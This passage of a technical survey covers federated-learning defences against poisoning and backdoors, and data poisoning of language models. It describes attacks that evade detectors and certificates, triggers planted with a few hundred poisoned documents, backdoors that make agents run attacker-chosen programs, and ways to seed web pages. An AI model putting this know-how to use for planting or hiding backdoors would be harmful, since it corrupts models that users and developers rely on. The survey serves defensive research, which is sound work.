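The defences so far compare clients only with one another and fail if malicious clients form a majority. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset itself and uses it as an independent reference. The paper reports that the model was as good as one trained by averaging without an attack, even when a large fraction of clients were malicious and used adaptive attacks.

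The server can compute its own update from this dataset in each round and compare the clients' updates with it. One such rule rescales every client's update to the length of the server's and weights it by the cosine of the angle between the two. It ignores any update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's, so an attacker who tries to reverse training has no influence.

A backdoor update can point in much the same direction as the server's own update. In the seven-worker example, clean data contain no trigger, so the server's update might be (1.0, 0). The attackers' vector (1.02, 0.05) is within 3 degrees of it and gets almost full weight. The attackers could instead send a vector at 45 degrees, which has a much larger trigger component and still gets 71% of the weight of an honest one. The combined update is then about (0.94, 0.16). Training continues almost normally, and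 the trigger weight moves three times as fast as it did under Krum with the original attack. The server can use clean examples to check whether an update helps the main task, but not to check a parameter that only the trigger uses.

### Inspecting and repairing models

A server can also examine how the clients' models behave. DeepSight, as Fang and Chen describe it, feeds random inputs to each client's model and checks the outputs for signs that the client's training data was concentrated on one class. It then groups similar clients and rejects groups with too many suspicious members. In another method, BAFFLE, the server asks a changing set of clients to test each new global model on their own data.

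Other methods try to remove a backdoor after it has entered the model. In distillation, the server trains a new model to reproduce the combined outputs of the clients' models on unlabelled data. If these data contain no trigger, the new model may not learn the backdoor. In pruning, clients rank some of the network's filters by how strongly they respond to ordinary data, and the server uses the combined ranking to choose which filters to remove. This may remove the backdoor if it depends on those filters.

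Each of these methods relies on assumptions about the attack, because no detector can find every possible backdoor without them. The F3BA attack broke those assumptions and got past DeepSight, two forms of distillation and a pruning method on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Pruning also sometimes removed weights that were important for the main task, which caused sudden drops in accuracy. DeepSight failed when clients' data differed so much that its groups became unstable.

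Bulyan, which was not designed for backdoors, was harder for F3BA to defeat. The attackers had to choose parameters by a different criterion and needed more rounds. With two malicious clients out of 20, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.4%, about chance level. With four, the most that Bulyan can tolerate among 20, it was 61.2%. Main-task accuracy was only 66.3% in the first test and 63.3% in the second.

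### Certificates for individual predictions

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer to a particular input, though that answer may be wrong even without an attack.

CRFL, a 2021 method that Fang and Chen tested, certifies predictions by adding noise to the model. During training, the server clips the model's parameters and adds random noise to them. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the finished model and takes a majority vote. For each input, CRFL calculates a radius that also depends on the amount of noise. The prediction is certified if the trigger that malicious clients add to their training data is smaller than this radius and the number of malicious clients is below a threshold.

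A simplified version of the argument shows why the noise matters. Suppose the models trained with and without the attack are a distance D apart, and the noise in each parameter has standard deviation s. If a label wins a share p of the votes around the clean model, it wins at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/s)

of the votes around the poisoned one, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A label with 90% of the votes therefore keeps its majority if D is less than 1.28s. For s = 0.001, the whole parameter vector may move by only 0.0013. CRFL improves on this by also adding noise during training, but a larger certified radius still requires more noise.

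In Fang and Chen's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, CRFL with a noise level of 0.001 stopped the two older attacks, but F3BA succeeded almost every time. F3BA's trigger was larger than the certified radius, so this result does not contradict the certificate. When Fang and Chen raised the noise until the radius covered the trigger, CRFL blocked F3BA in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half the accuracy that plain averaging achieved.

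An ensemble can give a certificate that holds for a trigger of any size. The server divides the clients into separate groups, trains one model per group and takes a majority vote. Each malicious client belongs to one group, so f of them can change at most f votes, whatever updates they send. If the leading label has A votes and the next has B, the prediction cannot change as long as

A − B > 2f.

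With 100 clients in 20 groups of five, a vote of 17 to 3 withstands six malicious clients, and even a unanimous vote withstands only nine. With smaller groups, the vote could withstand more malicious clients, but each model would have less training data. If only one client has examples of a rare class, only one of the 20 models can learn it, and the other 19 will outvote it.

Fang and Chen describe a related method by Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), in which the server trains each model on a random, possibly overlapping subset of clients. With 100 clients and subsets of ten, 58% of the possible subsets contain no malicious clients if five clients are malicious, but only 47% if seven are. Because 47% is less than half, no prediction can be certified against seven malicious clients, even if all the clean models agree. Fang and Chen did not test the method because it requires hundreds of models.

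### The conflict with secure aggregation

Most of these defences need to see each client's update. Because an update can reveal private training data, secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Aramoon, Chen and colleagues point out in *Meta Federated Learning* (2021) that this also lets an attacker submit any values without being noticed. The defences differ in how much effectiveness they lose when the server sees only sums of updates.

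| Defence | What the server needs | Can it use sums alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | The length of each update | Only if clients prove their updates are short enough |
| Sign-based learning rate | The sum of updates and the sum of signs | Yes, if clients prove their signs are valid |
| Dim-Krum and FLAME | Differences or angles between updates | No |
| Distillation | Each client's model | No |
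| Ensemble of separate groups | One sum per group | Yes |

The proofs in the table are cryptographic. A range proof, for example, shows that a number lies within a limit without revealing the number. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient range proofs for federated learning as an open research problem. Centred clipping has the same difficulty, because a malicious client could skip the clipping step. Nguyen and colleagues instead propose running FLAME inside secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their data.

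Aramoon and colleagues keep ordinary secure aggregation but apply it separately to several groups of clients in each round. The server sees one sum per group and applies a robust rule, such as Krum or the median, to these sums. Honest group averages vary less than individual updates, by a factor of about 4.5 for groups of 20, so unusual averages are easier to notice. On pictures of house numbers and traffic signs, they report better accuracy and stronger resistance to backdoors than with the usual arrangement.

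Their attackers either trained normally on poisoned data or scaled up their updates, and neither kind adapted to the grouping. As with bucketing, one malicious client can corrupt a whole group. If 1% of clients are malicious, about 18% of groups of 20 contain at least one. If 3.4% are malicious, half the groups do, and no robust rule can guarantee anything. An attacker also controls its group's average, as it would any plain average, and only has to make it resemble the other groups' averages.

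## Poisoned data and the training of large language models

An attacker can poison training data by posting text on a website that developers later collect. The attacker controls some of the data but never sends the server an update, and honest machines compute the gradients. This seems weaker than a Byzantine attack, because real examples cannot produce every possible gradient vector, but it is much easier to carry out.

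### When data can imitate any gradient

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that for some models the attacker loses nothing by using data. They study personalised models of the kind described earlier, where a penalty ties each user i's local model θᵢ to a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · Σ ‖ρ − θᵢ‖²,

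where Lᵢ is the user's own loss. If the local models are fixed, the best ρ is their average.

Suppose there are five users and one parameter, and the four honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. An attacker who wants ρ = −1 needs a local model of −9, as in the first example of a false vector. In linear regression, the attacker can choose random inputs x and label each one −9x. With enough of these examples, the standard training program fits a local model close to −9 while the attacker follows the protocol throughout.

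The theorem says that a gradient attack can bring ρ to a given target model if and only if some dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. The target can be any model, including one with a backdoor. The theorem has four conditions:

- Every user's loss is convex, which holds for linear and logistic regression but not for neural networks.
- The server's step size is constant.
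- The attacker's gradients converge to a limit during training.
- Any user who supplies enough data gets a local model as close as they like to the one they want, whatever the other users supply.

Designers want the last condition because it helps honest users, but it also lets the attacker install its −9. The theorem does not give the number of examples this takes, but Farhadkhani and colleagues needed very few in their experiments.

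They also found a simple protection, which is to penalise the distance ‖ρ − θᵢ‖ instead of its square. The best ρ is then the geometric median of the local models, so in the example it stays at 1.

### Poisoned images for neural networks

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, looked for images that reproduce a malicious gradient in a neural network. Their attacker acts at every training step.

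1. It estimates the honest gradients from its own data and computes a malicious one, such as the small shift of Baruch and colleagues.
2. It adjusts the pixels of a few images until their average gradient is as close as possible to the malicious one, keeping every pixel within the valid range.
3. It adds these images to the training batch.

An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable values and the network has far more parameters. With plain averaging and 1% of each batch poisoned, the attack still made three of four training runs diverge. Bouaziz and colleagues also applied Multi-Krum to the gradients of individual examples, setting it to tolerate 10% false gradients. When 5% of the batch was poisoned, Multi-Krum accepted 91% of the small-shift images, and accuracy fell sharply. It accepted almost none of the images designed to reverse the gradient.

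This attacker sees the current parameters, knows the aggregation rule and makes new images at every step. A person who posted a web page last year can do none of this. The attack also failed to ruin the same network trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step. With 20% of the data poisoned by small-shift images, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of 4.

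All these attacks were untargeted. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor does not need to search for a matching gradient, because they can write examples in which the desired output follows the trigger.

Bareilles and colleagues use such results to argue that robust aggregation matters even when training on a single machine, since that machine also averages gradients from many examples. This argument is harder to apply to backdoors in language models because of the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs.

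### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each contained the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

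An attack counted as successful if it raised perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

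Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

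"Near-constant" does not mean that 250 documents are always enough. *Homeopathic Learning*, a 2026 paper on fine-tuning, tested a planted behaviour in which the model answers Michael in German but does not use German for control prompts. It reports that with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B showed this behaviour after 500 poisoned examples but not after 400. With 500 poisoned examples, more clean data weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also found that sensitivity to poisoned text depends on model size and stage of training.

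The gibberish and German backdoors produce simple behaviours, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German one. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a program the attacker chose. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens and then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. They made 32 attempts per prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked. In a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, but on only 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. In a model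 with 0.6 billion parameters, the file-path trigger succeeded on 13.1%.

Hu and colleagues used about 100 million poisoned tokens for these results, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When they reduced the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. Post-training therefore does not reliably remove a backdoor, but a harmful backdoor may need many more than 250 poisoned documents to survive it.

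An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training corpus. To place 250 comments, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which automated software can do. These comments might have less effect than the whole documents that Souly and colleagues wrote, because each comment is only part of a page.

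### Fractions and counts

A Byzantine guarantee depends on the fraction f/n of Byzantine workers. If each token counted as a worker, the fraction for Souly and colleagues' largest model would be 0.0000016. The smallest possible robustness coefficient κ would be about the same, and the error floor κG² would be close to zero. Adding clean text would lower the floor further without necessarily weakening the backdoor, because the floor limits the gradient of the average loss, and 250 poisoned documents hardly affect that average.

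The earlier example with a trigger weight suggests why the count can matter more than the fraction. Suppose the server averages gradients over batches of b examples with step size γ, and each poisoned example pushes the trigger weight by v. Each poisoned example then moves the weight by γv/b, while clean examples do not move it because they never contain the trigger. After 250 poisoned examples, the weight has moved by 250γv/b, whether the corpus has a million clean documents or a billion. The number of poisoned examples in Manoj and Blum's theorem does not depend on the amount of clean data either. In a real network, clean examples do have some effect, because they also change the parameters that the backdoor uses.

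### Poison that every worker shares

Robust aggregation compares workers, so it works best when only a few of them have poisoned data. Suppose instead that 100 honest workers each process a million documents drawn at random from a corpus of 100 million, of which 250 are poisoned. On average, a worker receives 2.5 poisoned documents, and about 92 of the 100 receive at least one.

No worker is Byzantine, so f = 0, and all the data come from one distribution, so G = 0. The convergence theorem then gives an error floor of zero, but the loss in the theorem is the workers' loss on their own training data. That data now includes the poison, so even perfect aggregation would only make the model fit the poisoned corpus more accurately.

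A strict rule might still remove some of the poison. If the workers in this example train for 1,000 rounds, then in about 97% of the rounds at most one of them has a poisoned document. The coordinate-wise median could suppress that worker's unusual gradient. But it would also suppress the gradient from a fact that appears in only 250 documents, and users expect a large language model to know many such facts. The server cannot rely on workers' past behaviour either, because the poison reaches different workers in different rounds.

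### Federated fine-tuning

In federated fine-tuning, several organisations adapt an existing language model to their own examples without sharing those examples. Each organisation usually trains an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen model, and sends only the adapter to the server.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated federated instruction tuning with ten honest clients that had unknowingly collected poisoned examples containing triggers such as the word "Firstly". They tested two models of 7 billion parameters, and every client's data came from the same distribution. When 10% of all examples were poisoned and the poisoned examples were spread across every client, the backdoor succeeded 92.8% to 99.5% of the time. With 2% poisoned, it still succeeded more than 70% of the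 time.

Zhao and colleagues then poisoned only some clients' data, again 10% of each affected client's examples. Without a defence, the attack's success rate was below 1% with one affected client and above 60% with four. Krum kept it close to zero when fewer than half the clients were affected, and accuracy fell by only 1% to 2%. When most clients had poisoned data, Krum failed because a typical update carried the backdoor.

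The paper calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but its results support this claim only when most clients are affected. Krum even did better than its guarantee, which covers at most three Byzantine workers among ten. The conditions favoured Krum because the clients had similar data and nobody tried to imitate clean updates.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) also simulates an attack, but here the server is the attacker. It reconstructs text from a fifth of the clients' gradients, uses other language models to build a poisoned dataset from that text, and trains the backdoor into models with 8 billion parameters. The poisoned models answered clean questions almost as well as clean models did. Robust aggregation cannot prevent this attack because it depends on a reliable server.

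### Training by volunteers over the internet

Some groups have trained language models on volunteers' machines. In the Covenant-72B run of Lidin and colleagues, the validator favoured updates that lowered the loss on small batches of data. An update that plants a backdoor can also lower that loss if the attacker trains on ordinary text as well.

*Agora* (2026) describes an open run that trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards, and a few of the operator's own. Agora splits the model's layers among machines, which pass intermediate results to one another. Krum and the median compare updates to the same parameters, so they would not check these intermediate results.

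All the contributors trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. If an attacker had placed poisoned pages in that collection, honest contributors would have trained on them, as in the example with 100 workers.

The backdoor success rates above come from simulations and from models that researchers poisoned themselves, so they do not measure how vulnerable these two runs were. Research on robust rules is also further from practice than these runs. For example, the main experiment with Byzantine-robust Muon trained only an image classifier.

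### Giskard: a private median without a server

Volunteers may not want to trust a central server, which could plant a backdoor or extract private data from their updates. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for participants to compute an approximate coordinate-wise median themselves without revealing their updates. The method finds each parameter's median by repeatedly halving an interval.

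1. Everyone receives the midpoint p of the current interval.
2. Each participant compares its own value with p and submits 1 if the value is at most p, or 0 otherwise.
3. The participants add up these bits. If more than half of all participants submitted 1, the search continues in the lower half of the interval, and otherwise in the upper half.

In the example with seven workers, suppose the interval runs from −2 to 2 and both attackers claim their value is −2. At p = 0, only the attackers submit 1, so the search moves up. At p = 1, the honest workers with values 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 also submit 1, which brings the count to five, so the search moves down. Further steps approach 0.9, the median of the seven values.

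To keep the bits private, each participant splits its bit into shares and sends them to a small committee of other participants. A few shares reveal nothing, but the committee can add shares from many participants without learning any individual bit. It also checks that each hidden number b satisfies b(1 − b) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. A Byzantine participant can therefore change a count by at most one. Committees pass their totals up a tree to a root committee, which adds random noise for privacy, reveals the result and sends out the next midpoint.

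The method tolerates Byzantine participants up to a quarter of the total. The median itself could withstand almost half, but the cryptography needs fewer than a quarter of the members of every committee to be Byzantine. Without the privacy noise, Touat and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most

2 · (n − f) / (⌈n/2⌉ − f)

times the honest variance, plus a small rounding error. For n = 100 and f = 10, the factor is 4.5, close to the earlier bound of 5.06 for the ordinary median.

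The tree spreads the work much more evenly than a single committee would. With a million participants, 1% of them Byzantine, the busiest participant sends and receives 722 times less data. Touat and colleagues estimated this figure using a model based on the program's individual steps, rather than measuring it on a million machines.

Even so, the amount of data transferred is far too large for a language model. If 10% of a million participants were Byzantine, the busiest participant would have to transfer 1.99 terabytes to find the median of a single parameter in ten steps, which takes more than four hours at 1 gigabit per second. The amount grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a model with a million parameters would require that participant to transfer about 2 million terabytes per round.

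Touat and colleagues tested accuracy on small image datasets, without running the cryptography. When 25 of 100 participants were Byzantine and used inner-product manipulation, the method reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits if participants had similar data, but only 18% if their data were very different. Adding the privacy noise to the counts did much less harm than adding it to each update. In a test with 11,850 participants and the same attack, accuracy was 63.1% with noisy counts and 10% with the ordinary median of noisy updates.

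These attacks were untargeted. Giskard has the same weakness against backdoors as the median it approximates, because attackers can still shift a trigger weight wherever honest values differ. It also hides individual updates, so no participant could inspect a suspicious one.
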